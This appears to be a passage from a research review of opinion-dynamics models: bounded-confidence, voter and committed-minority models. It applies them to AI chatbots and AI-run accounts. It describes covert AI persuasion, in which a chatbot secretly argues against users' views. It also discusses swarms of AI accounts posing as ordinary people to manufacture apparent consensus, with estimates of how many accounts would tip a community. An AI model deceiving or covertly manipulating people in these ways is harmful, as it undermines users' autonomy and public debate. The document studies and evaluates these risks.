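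### Other models with rival sources

An older model had already produced one-sided outcomes from equal pressure on both sides. In *How can extremism prevail?*, Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues (2002) simulated 200 people on the same −1 to 1 scale and made those at the two ends more certain of their views, and therefore more influential. In one run, 10% of the population were extremists, half at each end, and the moderates were open to a very wide range of opinions. About 98% of the moderates joined the negative extreme. In another run with the same settings, nearly all of them stayed in the centre. A mean-field version with a perfectly even starting distribution always gave a symmetric result, but any slight asymmetry tipped the population to one side.

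Deffuant and colleagues also obtained one-sided outcomes in the ordinary bounded-confidence model, so a drift to one side doesn't require Zheng and Porter's rule for choosing a source. The drift seems to depend on moderates being open-minded, since 96% of them ignored the extremists when they were much less open.

In other models, people in the middle stay there. *Characteristics of Successful Opinion Leaders in a Bounded Confidence Model* (Chen, Glass and McCartney, 2016) placed two leaders at 0.2 and 0.8 on the 0-to-1 scale, in a group of 200 that followed the Hegselmann–Krause rule. The first leader had the weight of 50 ordinary people. With ε = 0.4, neither leader gained any followers until the second had the weight of about 300. People in the middle were within range of both leaders and averaged their opinions, with no preference for the nearer one. In Zheng and Porter's equation, this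 indifference corresponds to a steepness of 0, at which the midpoint is always stable.

With ε = 0.2, few people could hear both leaders, and the one with more weight ended up with fewer followers, for the same reason that a single broadcaster can lose by sending too many messages. Glass and Glass likewise found that two stubborn groups can moderate everyone else's opinions. They also found that small changes in the groups' size or position can switch the whole population from one group to the other.

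Real news outlets are numerous and differ in quality as well as political position. Brooks and Porter (2019), in *A Model for the Influence of Media on the Ideology of Content*, took the political positions and quality ratings of 103 outlets from a published chart and added them to a college Facebook network of 962 accounts. Each account accepted low-quality content only if it was close to the account's own position. Two communities formed, a politically moderate one that shared fairly high-quality content and a more conservative one that shared lower-quality content. Brooks and Porter assigned each outlet the followers closest to it at the start, and these followers couldn't switch later. In Zheng and Porter's model, by contrast, people choose again each time they hear from a source, so a whole cluster can change its main source as it moves.

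Two opposed sources can divide a population even without a sharp cut-off in influence. In *Emergence of polarization in a sigmoidal bounded-confidence model of opinion dynamics*, Brooks, Chodrow and Porter (2022) made influence decline smoothly with the distance between opinions and varied how steeply it declined. When distance had no effect, a network with two opposed zealots had only one possible end state, with people's opinions spread out between those of the zealots. As the decline became steeper, sharply polarized end states also appeared.

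All these sources ignore their competitors. *Influence of media on collective debates* (Quattrociocchi, Caldarelli and Scala, 2013) instead has each outlet move toward or away from the most popular rival it is connected to. When half of the connections between outlets were hostile, the population never reached consensus, even if people were open to every opinion on the scale. The number of clusters stayed about the same, but their positions kept changing.

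### Rival AI systems

If two AI systems held opposed positions, Zheng and Porter's result suggests that giving them equal reach would not guarantee a balanced public. Whether the public began to drift toward one system would depend on how strongly people favored the system they agreed with, and an experiment with 1,884 Americans gives some indication of that preference. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) report in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap in choices was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in a later one that paid for accurate answers.

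Törnberg and colleagues simulate such choices with a rule that makes a system less attractive the further it is from the user politically. A parameter α sets how much this distance matters. For a user between two systems at M and −M, the rule is the same as Zheng and Porter's with a steepness of 2α, so the midpoint becomes unstable when αM exceeds 1.

The experiment doesn't determine α, because a given gap could reflect strong reactions to small political differences or weak reactions to large ones. Törnberg and colleagues' estimates run from about 1 to 4, depending on how different they assume users find the systems, which puts the threshold for M between 0.25 and nearly 1.

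The gap itself is more informative. If typical Democrats and Republicans are further from the centre than the two systems, the rule predicts a gap of tanh(αM). A drift would require a gap above 76 points, since tanh(1) is 0.76. If the partisans were only half as far out as the systems, a gap above 46 points would be enough. The measured gaps are well below both thresholds, so at this level of preference, a population gathered at the midpoint should stay there. The comparison is rough because participants chose among four systems, while the model has two sources.

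Habit may also keep the population from drifting toward one broadcaster. In the experiment, 71% of participants returned to a system they had previously preferred. People who keep using one system, even as their opinions change, would still hear its side while their friends moved the other way. This would probably make a lasting division more likely than a shift of the whole population.

Current AI systems also don't behave much like two fixed, opposed broadcasters. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six on abortion. GPT refused to take a position in only 7% of its answers, while the other five refused in 76% to 100%. When the systems did take a position, all but one adjusted it to the user, so two people with opposite views could hear different positions from the same system. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model's average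 political leaning can differ from its position on a particular topic, such as climate change. Someone who picks a system for its general politics may therefore hear the opposing view on a specific issue, which would weaken the preference that drives the drift.

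## Voter models and AI accounts that never change their view

In the voter model, a single contact with a source can change anyone's mind, because a person who copies someone switches completely, however firm their earlier view was. More exposure therefore always helps the source, whereas in bounded-confidence models a source can cut itself off from part of the population by sending too many messages.

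### One source without opponents

Suppose a source that always promotes opinion 1 accounts for a share p of people's contacts, and a share x of people hold that opinion. At each contact, a person with opinion 0 switches to 1 with probability p + (1 − p)x, and a person with opinion 1 switches to 0 with probability (1 − p)(1 − x).

To get the change in x, multiply the first probability by 1 − x, the share of people at 0, and subtract the second multiplied by x. Conversations between people contribute (1 − p)x(1 − x) in each direction and cancel, as they do without a source. Only the source's contribution remains:

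dx/dt = p(1 − x)

One unit of time is one contact per person. If x₀ is the share at the start, the solution is

x(t) = 1 − (1 − x₀)e^(−pt)

If p = 0.01 and 30% of the population holds the source's opinion at the start, support reaches 50% after 100 × ln(0.7/0.5), or about 34, contacts per person, and 90% after about 195. If people discuss the issue twice a week, support reaches 50% in four months and 90% in almost two years. A larger p shortens these times but doesn't change the end point, because any unopposed source eventually persuades everyone.

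After 34 contacts, 71% of people have never heard from the source directly. Some of them hold its opinion because they copied it from someone else, but about as many people have heard from the source and then copied the opposite view from a friend. The equation would be the same if people never talked to each other and only occasionally heard from the source, so on average, conversation in the voter model neither amplifies nor weakens a source's direct effect. If only one contact in ten with the source changed a person's mind, p would effectively fall to 0.001, and it would take about 340 contacts per person for half the population to hold the source's opinion.

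In a small group, chance can temporarily outweigh the influence of a weak source. *Polarization and Consensus by Opposing External Sources* (Bhat and Redner, 2019) derives the probability that a group becomes unanimous for the source's view before it becomes unanimous against it. For 128 people who consult the source as often as they consult any one other member, the formula gives a 78% chance when support for that view starts at 30%, compared with 30% without the source. Unanimity against the source's view would not be permanent, since the source could still win someone over and start the process again.

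### Opposing sources and spontaneous changes of mind

An opponent changes the end point. If one source promotes opinion 1 with exposure share p₊ and another promotes opinion 0 with exposure share p₋, the conversation terms cancel as before, which leaves

dx/dt = p₊(1 − x) − p₋x

The share stops changing at

x = p₊/(p₊ + p₋)

If one source has twice its opponent's exposure, two thirds of the population end up holding its view. If both sources double their exposure, the population reaches the same split twice as fast.

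People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to either source or to other people, such as losing a job. Modelers represent this by letting each person switch spontaneously to the other opinion at a rate a. With a single source, the equation becomes

dx/dt = (a + p)(1 − x) − ax

and the final share is (a + p)/(2a + p). Spontaneous switching therefore has the same average effect as two extra sources of equal strength, one on each side.

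| What works against the source | Final share at p = 0.01 | Final share at p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| An opponent with exposure share 0.001 | 91% | 95% |
| An opponent with exposure share 0.01 | 50% | 67% |
| Spontaneous switching at rate 0.001 | 92% | 95% |
| Spontaneous switching at rate 0.01 | 67% | 75% |
| Spontaneous switching at rate 0.1 | 52% | 55% |

In every case with opposition, doubling the source's exposure raises its final share but less than doubles it, and the share doesn't jump suddenly at any level of exposure. In the bounded-confidence model of Carletti and colleagues, by contrast, a population with a confidence bound just below 0.28 always splits, while one just above it can unite behind the source if the timing is right. This threshold exists because some people's views are too far from the source's for it to influence them. In the voter model,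 a lifelong opponent is as easy to convert as someone who switched sides yesterday, so the model probably overstates how much a source can achieve among people with firm views.

A source's effect also depends on the number of available opinions. In *Zealots in multi-state noisy voter models*, Khalil and Galla (2020) let people switch spontaneously to any of several alternatives at the same rate. With M opinions, their rates imply that a single source's opinion ends with a share of (a + p)/(Ma + p). If p and a are both 0.01, the source raises its opinion's share from 20% to 33% when there are four other opinions, and from 50% to 67% when there is only one.

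### Zealots

A sender can also influence a population from within, through zealots. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) studies populations with Z₊ zealots for one opinion and Z₋ for the other. When everyone is equally likely to meet everyone, the zealots' share of the population is also their share of contacts. The equation for two sources therefore applies, and average support for the first opinion among the other members settles at Z₊/(Z₊ + Z₋).

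Mobilia and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of 1,000 people, 180 of them zealots. Average support for a view was 50% when the zealots were evenly divided, 67% when 120 were for it and 60 against, and 90% when 162 were for it and 18 against. Twelve zealots for it and six against would also give 67%, but the population would take ten times as long to approach that level.

Having fewer zealots also makes support less steady. Mobilia and colleagues found that the typical fluctuation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of zealots, whatever the size of the population. An exact formula in *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) gives the size of these fluctuations in a large population. With one zealot on each side, every level of support from 0 to 100% is equally likely in the long run. With 10 on each side, support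 typically differs from 50% by about 11 percentage points. The figure falls to 3.5 points with 100 on each side and 1.1 points with 1,000.

Mobilia and colleagues concluded that "just a few zealots" can prevent a consensus or even a solid majority. This is true in the long run, but a large country can take extremely long to get there. The population approaches its final state at a rate equal to the zealots' share of contacts. If 200 zealots live among 300 million people who mix at random, this takes about 1.5 million contacts per person, or more than 14,000 years at two contacts a week. The effect of an actual campaign would depend on the zealots' share of people's conversations, not just on the number of zealots.

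Zealots can have much more influence when everyone is connected to them but to few other people. Braha and de Aguiar estimated that this multiplies each zealot's influence by (n − 1)/d, where n is the number of ordinary members and d is the number of other ordinary members each one is connected to. In a city of a million people with 100 contacts each, one zealot who is in touch with everybody has about as much influence as 10,000 zealots who mix at random. Few people could keep up that many relationships, but an account whose posts appear in everyone's feed comes close.

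Khalil, San Miguel and Toral (2017), in *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model*, combined zealots with spontaneous switching. Without zealots, if people switch spontaneously less than once in every N contacts, where N is the size of the population, the population spends most of its time close to unanimity and occasionally swings from one opinion to the other. If they switch more often than that, both opinions usually have substantial support. The threshold falls as the population grows, so in a country of millions even very rare switching is enough to maintain support for both opinions.

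Khalil and colleagues showed that equal numbers of zealots on the two sides have the same effect as extra spontaneous switching. One zealot on each side is enough to eliminate the near-unanimous state if both can influence everyone. Unequal numbers also tilt the population toward the larger group. If all the zealots are on one side, unanimity for their opinion remains the most likely state only when people switch spontaneously less than about once per N contacts.

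### The model behind the 10% threshold

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) found in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* that a committed minority can take over a population once it exceeds 10%. This often-cited result comes from the binary agreement model, a version of the "naming game" used to study how groups settle on a common word, not from the voter model.

In this model, a person can hold opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a speaker voices one of their opinions to a listener. If the listener doesn't hold that opinion, they add it. If the listener already holds it, both people drop any other opinion. Committed members always hold A, and everyone else starts with B.

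A person at B therefore has to hear A twice in a row before holding only A. When nearly everyone says B, most people who have heard A once hear B next and go back to holding only B. If one statement in twenty is for A, the chance of hearing A twice in a row is one in 400. As support for A grows, this chance rises faster than the support does, which produces a threshold.

Xie and colleagues calculated the threshold as 9.79% for a very large, well-mixed population. With 5% committed to A, about 89% of the population in their equations ends up holding B alone, and fewer than 1% become uncommitted supporters of A. Just below the threshold, 65% still hold B alone, but everyone adopts A once the committed share is just above it. In a finite population, chance eventually produces a takeover even below the threshold, but the time this takes grows exponentially with population size. Above the threshold,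 the takeover time grows only with the logarithm of population size.

The voter model has no such threshold. With 5% committed to A and nobody committed to B, the number of people who hold B halves after about 14 contacts per person and eventually falls to zero. Anyone who applies the 10% figure to a campaign therefore assumes that people need repeated exposure before they switch, and that the majority can pull them back in the meantime.

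The threshold also varies among models that have one. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), the naming game gives thresholds from 10% to 40% when people differ in how committed they are. In *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast*, Raineri, Ye and Zino (2026) model people who choose both an opinion and an action, such as whether to wear a face mask. The committed group required ranges from a small minority to almost half the population. In a well-mixed population, the threshold in their model is just below 50% when people mostly follow what others do, and lower when other people's opinions count for more.

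Experiments have found tipping points among real people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment on social conventions and later work by Andreoni and colleagues, who could predict the tipping point from measurable features of a group. But a convention is useful mainly because other people follow it. Someone who opposes a tax gains much less by agreeing with the majority, so these experiments are weak evidence for a tipping point in political opinion.

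### AI accounts that pose as ordinary people

An AI-run social media account can promote one position indefinitely without ever being persuaded, which makes it a zealot in voter models. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns about large coordinated groups of such accounts. It defines a malicious swarm as AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work toward common goals in varied styles, and adjust to people's responses as they go. A swarm also needs little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

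If an operator adds 1,000 of these accounts to an online community of 20,000 people, and everyone is equally likely to read anyone's posts, about 4.8% of contacts are with the accounts. In the voter model with no committed opponents, half of the people who disagreed with the accounts have switched after about 15 contacts each. If 500 of the people are committed to the other side, two thirds of the remaining 19,500 end up holding the accounts' position.

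In the binary agreement model without committed opponents, 1,000 accounts are below the threshold and convert almost nobody, but 2,500 accounts, which make up 11% of the enlarged community, convert everyone. A moderator could stop the takeover by deleting 1,500 of the 2,500 accounts. In the voter model, the same deletions would only slow the takeover or, if there were 500 committed opponents, lower final support for the accounts' view from 83% to 67%. The benefit of catching only some of the accounts therefore depends on whether people need repeated exposure to change their view.

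Both calculations assume that every account posts equally often. AI accounts can post far more than people do, and if each of the 1,000 posted ten times as often as a typical member, they would produce a third of everything people read. On the other hand, the models also assume that a stranger's post is as influential as a friend's. In the voter model, disguising the accounts helps their operator only if it makes people more willing to listen. Otherwise the accounts have the same effect as an openly labelled broadcaster that supplies the same share of what people read.

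Schroeder and colleagues worry most that many seemingly independent voices create a false impression of majority agreement, which they argue moves people more than evidence does. The voter model leaves this out because each member copies one contact at a time and never notices how many others agree. *Opinion dynamics*, the review by Starnini and colleagues, also covers q-voter models, in which people respond to a group of q contacts that all hold the same opinion. If one contact in ten is with an AI account and everyone else disagrees with those accounts, three randomly chosen contacts will all be AI accounts only once in a thousand times. An operator can create that unanimous group at will by having three accounts reply to the same person, so coordination would matter much more in this model than in the basic one.

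### The evidence on AI swarms

Some of what Schroeder and colleagues describe has already happened. They cite deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copied articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that AI developers would collect them as training data. These cases show that propagandists use AI or try to influence it, but not that a swarm has changed public opinion. Schroeder and colleagues also discuss the large human-run Russian campaign of 2016, which had no detectable effect on opinions.

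Other claims rest on simulations and laboratory experiments. The evidence cited for the claim that agents can infiltrate vulnerable communities and win followers is a simulation of a social network by Truong and colleagues. The idea that groups of agents could abruptly adopt new norms comes from experiments on populations of language models, which a later section covers. Studies in which a language model changed people's beliefs tested conversations with individuals, not coordinated accounts in a community.

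The most serious harms Schroeder and colleagues describe are forecasts. These harms include manufactured consensus across political divides, mass harassment that drives critics out of public life, and millions of automated tests to find the most effective messages. They call the pathways to these harms "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms rank and moderate content. They don't estimate how many people a swarm would convince or present an opinion-dynamics model of their own.

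Evidence of deployment has grown since then. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots on social media. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in data from the 2024 US presidential election. But *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) still found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. It distinguishes swarms from AI-assisted content and centrally managed fake personas, so thousands of bots don't necessarily amount to a swarm.

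None of this shows how the accounts affect opinion. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, notes that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether such campaigns influence the public remains an open question. To make a forecast with the voter model, a researcher would need to know the accounts' share of what people read and the chance that reading a post changes someone's mind, and counts of accounts or posts don't provide either figure.

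### A test on French election data

In *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations*, Vendeville (2025) tested the voter model on individual Twitter users during the 2017 French presidential campaign, using six months of retweets. Other researchers had already read the users' posts and profiles and recorded which of five parties each account supported.

Vendeville treated 1,487 accounts of political organisations, such as official party accounts, as zealots. The other 15,607 accounts were ordinary users, and the model received no information about their party. It assumed that each user copied other accounts in proportion to how often the user retweeted them.

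Under these assumptions, each user's opinion keeps changing, but the long-run chance that they support a given party has a fixed value. It equals the average of that chance among the accounts they retweet, weighted by how often they retweet each one. A party's own account has a 100% chance of supporting that party. Vendeville solved the resulting equations for all users at once and predicted that each user supported the party they had the highest chance of supporting.

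The prediction was correct for 92.5% of users, ranging from 81% for supporters of the Socialists to 95% for supporters of the far-right National Front. The overall accuracy is high for a choice among five parties, especially since the people who assigned the original labels agreed with each other only 89% of the time.

Much of the accuracy came from the fact that people mostly retweet organisations they support. Among the 73% of users who had retweeted at least one political organisation, picking the party they retweeted most was correct 95.1% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the full voter model. The model's main advantage was that it could also classify the remaining 27%, by following chains of retweets through other users. The overall figures imply that it was right for a little over 80% of them.

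Accuracy also depended on the type of connection, falling to 64% when Vendeville used mentions instead of retweets. With mentions, the model identified only 2% of National Front supporters correctly. People often mention opponents to criticise them, so a mention is a poor sign of agreement.

This result shows that retweets indicate party support, but not that they cause it. A Socialist who already agreed with the other Socialists they retweet produces the same data as one persuaded by those accounts. The labels and retweets also come from the same campaign, so the model recovered opinions that people already held and had often stated publicly. Vendeville calculated only the long-run state and did not test whether anyone changed their mind, or how quickly.

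Taken literally, the model implies that people change their views often. It gives Socialist supporters an average 71% chance of holding their own party's position, so they would support some other party 29% of the time. The study has no data on whether they did. To test a forecast of persuasion, researchers would need to measure the same people's opinions before and after a change in what they see. They would also need to assign that change at random, since people otherwise choose sources they already agree with.

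## How far AI messages move individual people

Randomized experiments can show whether messages change people's minds, which Vendeville's retweet data could not. They also test the bounded-confidence rule's assumptions that people ignore opinions more than ε from their own and that every exposure closes the same share μ of the remaining gap. Both assumptions fit the evidence poorly, since people often move toward very distant opinions and the effects of AI messages fade within weeks or months.

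### Do people ignore distant opinions?

In *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) asked Dutch university students to rate, from 0 to 100, their opinion on an issue with no correct answer. They then showed the students one other person's opinion and asked them to rate the issue again. The students knew nothing else about the other person. In the first of two experiments, 89 students gave 617 responses after seeing another person's opinion.

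The average shift kept growing with distance, whereas bounded confidence predicts that it grows only up to ε and then drops to zero. The fitted curve implies that students moved about 10 points toward an opinion 50 points away and 17 points toward one 80 points away, roughly a fifth of the gap in both cases. The curve included a term for influence weakening at large distances, but it was small and not statistically significant.

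The second experiment paired 100 students in real time, and Takács and colleagues checked whether bounded confidence could explain why many of them didn't change their answers. In the quarter of cases where the two opinions were closest, 75% of students kept their answers, compared with about 51% at middle and large distances. Bounded confidence predicts the opposite pattern, with students who are far apart keeping their answers most often. The standard rule also moves everyone within range by the same share of the gap between the two opinions, so it can't explain why some students within range moved and others didn't. A rule in which people listen about half the time, whatever the distance, would fit these data better.

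Random variation in the answers may account for part of the shift. A student whose first answer was unusually far from the other person's would tend to give a closer second answer, even without being persuaded. But random variation would also have moved many students away from the other opinion. When students had seen only a number and the researchers had done nothing to make them dislike its source, 35% moved toward the number and 7% moved away.

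Balietti, Getoor and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing opinion polarization*, used longer messages and a more divisive issue. Each of 1,068 Americans read an essay about wealth redistribution, written by an earlier participant who either shared their view or opposed it. Readers answered nine questions before and after reading, which placed their views on a scale from −27 to +27. Opposing essays moved readers on both sides of the issue closer to the writer's view, even when the readers held strong views.

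The gap between reader and writer shrank most when they started 15 to 20 points apart, about a third of the scale. This is some evidence that influence weakens with distance, but not that it stops at a particular distance. Balietti and colleagues attribute this peak partly to the mix of people at each distance. Readers with strong views became more extreme when they read an essay from their own side, and relatively few such pairs were 15 to 20 points apart.

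An online game showed more clearly what people do when two opinions are far apart. In *Person-to-person opinion dynamics*, Adams, White and Araujo (2022) asked players to find a hidden dot. Players first saw a blue circle, which was always a reliable guide to the dot's position. They then saw a red circle, along with the chance that it was reliable, and drew their own circle. The blue circle stood for a person's existing opinion and the red one for somebody else's. The data came from 3,760 games played by 257 people.

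When the two circles were far apart and the red one was 80% reliable, players moved 44% of the way toward it on average. Some stayed with the blue circle, some switched to the red one, and others settled in between. When the red circle was only 20% reliable, players moved 13% of the way on average. Adams and colleagues were testing a theory that people ignore a sufficiently distant opinion even from a reliable source, but these players did not. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013) had reported the same three responses among 59 people who revised factual estimates after seeing another person's answer. However, experiments on factual questions are weaker evidence about politics, because people have less reason to defend a guess than a political view.

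None of these experiments supports a sharp cut-off at ε, which undermines the prediction that a source can permanently cut itself off from part of the population. In simulations by Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues, a one-in-a-thousand chance of listening to a distant opinion was enough to merge separate clusters eventually, whereas the students studied by Takács and colleagues changed their answers about half the time. *Polarization on Social Media* (Keijzer, Mäs and Flache, 2024) found only weak evidence that people are repelled by opinions far from their own, and only when the disagreement was very large.

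### Open conversations and covert remarks

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The shifts below are relative to a control group that talked with an AI about something non-political.

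| Persuader | Average shift toward the proposal (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI systems (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims shifted opinion more, whether or not the claims were accurate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments that also point to factual content as a main source of AI persuasiveness.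 Opinion-dynamics models normally treat every contact with a source as equal, but a passing remark and a conversation with 37 claims are unlikely to have the same μ.

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. They built a chatbot platform, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued with 1,422 of these voters against their views on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The researchers told it to raise the subject only where it fit naturally, at most once per conversation, and to argue its side in one or two sentences.

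Everyone else used an ordinary version of the chatbot. At the end, about 510 of these people had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view. That conversation moved opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.05 points for the eight weeks of covert argument. On whether to support a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted 21% of people to the side the AI argued for, and the covert campaign shifted 1%. The true covert effect on that question could easily be zero (confidence interval −1.6% to 3.7%). The 0.05-point shift, measured on an average of three questions, was barely statistically significant.

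This experiment also tests whether people move further when they start further from the AI's position. Because the AI always argued against a person's earlier position, people with stronger views started further from the position it argued for. Someone at one end of the five-point scale was four points from the opposite end, while a neutral person was two points from it. With a constant μ, the first person should move twice as far. Velez and colleagues found no such increase. If anything, the open conversation moved people with stronger views slightly less, although this difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis excluded participants who began neutral. The decline was also much too small to suggest a cut-off.

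Hackenburg and colleagues' results fit a constant μ better. If AI and human persuaders each close a fixed share of the gap, the AI's lead should be larger where the gap is larger. Its lead was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial agreement and 3.7 points among those with fairly high agreement. They note, however, that people who already agreed also had less room to move. Of those who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups.

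### How quickly the effects fade

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months later. In the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, the AI raised donations much more than professional canvassers did, but after about four and a half months neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

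Hackenburg and colleagues argue that because some of the effect on opinion lasted, participants are unlikely to have just been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. That is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained, but the argument is weaker for the other 11, which could include some answers given to please the researchers as well as real changes of mind that didn't last.

Velez and colleagues did not measure how long their basic-income effects lasted. They had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. They did spend nine weeks following an earlier pilot, in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot covertly argued to half of them that social media was good for mental health and gave the other half a balanced account. The one-sided version initially moved opinion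 by 0.17 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and in the basic-income survey it was about 1.4 points on the five-point scale. The effect fell to 0.10 standard deviations after three weeks, then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several weeks. By the final survey it was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant.

### Converting a shift into a compromise rate

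In the bounded-confidence models, a source at S shifts a person at x by μ(S − x). The compromise rate is therefore

μ = shift / (S − x)

The AI's position, S, is hard to determine. A persuader who argues for a policy doesn't usually state a position on the survey's scale, so the researcher has to assume one. If S is 1, or full agreement, a person who starts at 0.5 has a gap of 0.5, and a shift of 0.129 gives a μ of 0.26. If the AI's arguments support only moderate agreement, say 0.8, the gap is 0.3 and the same shift gives a μ of 0.43.

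In the table below, the AI is at one end of the scale, and Hackenburg and colleagues' typical participant is assumed to have started at the midpoint. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against people's existing views, so their typical participant started further from the AI, with an assumed gap of 0.75.

| Exposure | Shift on the 0-to-1 scale | Assumed gap | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
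| Conversation about UK policy, measured immediately | 0.129 | 0.5 | 26% |
| The same conversation after 5 to 10 months | 0.019 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Open conversation about basic income, measured immediately | 0.12 | 0.75 | 16% |
| Eight weeks of covert argument about basic income | 0.013 | 0.75 | 1.7% |

Even on one issue, how far opinion moves depends on the participants and the AI system. In a separate test before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues recruited people from an online survey platform for a single conversation about basic income. One of their two AI models moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and the other by 0.82. The open conversation in the main experiment moved opinion by 0.36.

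All these rates are lower than the 0.5 that Carletti and colleagues, and Zheng and Porter, used for each message. In Zheng and Porter's equation for a single cluster, lowering the rate for messages to 0.2 slows the drift toward one source by a factor of 2.5 but doesn't change where it stops.

In the voter model, the shift instead gives the share of contacts with the source that lead a person to adopt its opinion. A shift of 21 percentage points means that an open conversation converted roughly one person in five, so the source's effective exposure share is about a fifth of its actual share of contacts.

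### Why eight weeks added up to so little

If μ is constant, each exposure leaves a share 1 − μ of the gap. After k exposures, the share that a person has closed is

1 − (1 − μ)^k

Weak messages would then have a large effect if a source repeated them often enough. Twenty exposures that each close 5% of the gap would together close 64% of it. The open conversation about basic income closed 16% of the gap, and eight weekly conversations that were each as effective would close 75%. The covert campaign closed less than 2% of the gap.

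Much of the difference arose because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues chose the topic because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the participants had encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform. Even so, 40% of participants never saw the chatbot mention basic income. Only 44% had a conversation in which it clearly argued its assigned side, and they averaged 2.7 such conversations. If each of these had been as effective as the open conversation, the campaign would still have closed up to 17% of the average gap, about ten times what it did.

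The covert arguments must therefore have been much weaker as well as rare. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.094 points among people the campaign reached, which is about 3% of a three-point gap. Dividing this by 2.7 conversations gives a μ of about 0.01 per conversation. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Secrecy alone probably doesn't explain the weakness, because the social-media pilot was also covert and had a larger effect. However, participants in that pilot were already discussing the subject on which the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

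At a μ of 0.01, twenty remarks would close about a fifth of the gap if their effects never faded. An average participant would need two and a half years to hear twenty at the rate in this experiment. With messages this weak, a drift that takes about five years in Zheng and Porter's model would take more than two centuries.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether more exposure had more effect. They used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would get. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.9 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.8, but the campaign moved both groups about equally. The test was too weak to rule out a build-up. With a μ of 0.01, one extra remark would add only about 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations, and the experiment could not reliably detect a difference that small.

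Fading is a more serious problem for the formula. Suppose people keep only a share ρ of their total shift from one exposure to the next and otherwise return toward their starting opinion, much as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. If y is the share of the original gap that a person has closed just after an exposure, it falls to ρy before the next one. That exposure then closes μ of what remains, so y becomes ρy + μ(1 − ρy). It stops growing when

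y = μ / (1 − ρ(1 − μ))

In the social-media pilot, 58% of the effect remained after three weeks, equivalent to keeping about 84% each week. With one exposure a week and a μ of 0.05, a person would move at most about a quarter of the way to the source's position, however long the campaign lasted. With a μ of 0.01, the limit is about 6%. A source could raise this limit by sending messages more often, so frequency matters here for a different reason than in the model of Carletti and colleagues.

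The covert campaign's effect appears to fade in this way. The estimated effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had an opening for a conversation about basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, 0.06 among those with an opening in the previous week, and 0.03 among all participants. These comparisons aren't randomized, and people who talk about the economy with a chatbot may differ from those who don't. Assuming a constant weekly loss is also too simple. It would leave only about 2% of an effect after five months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found about 15% remaining after five to ten months. If part of each shift lasts, the effects of repeated messages could still slowly accumulate.

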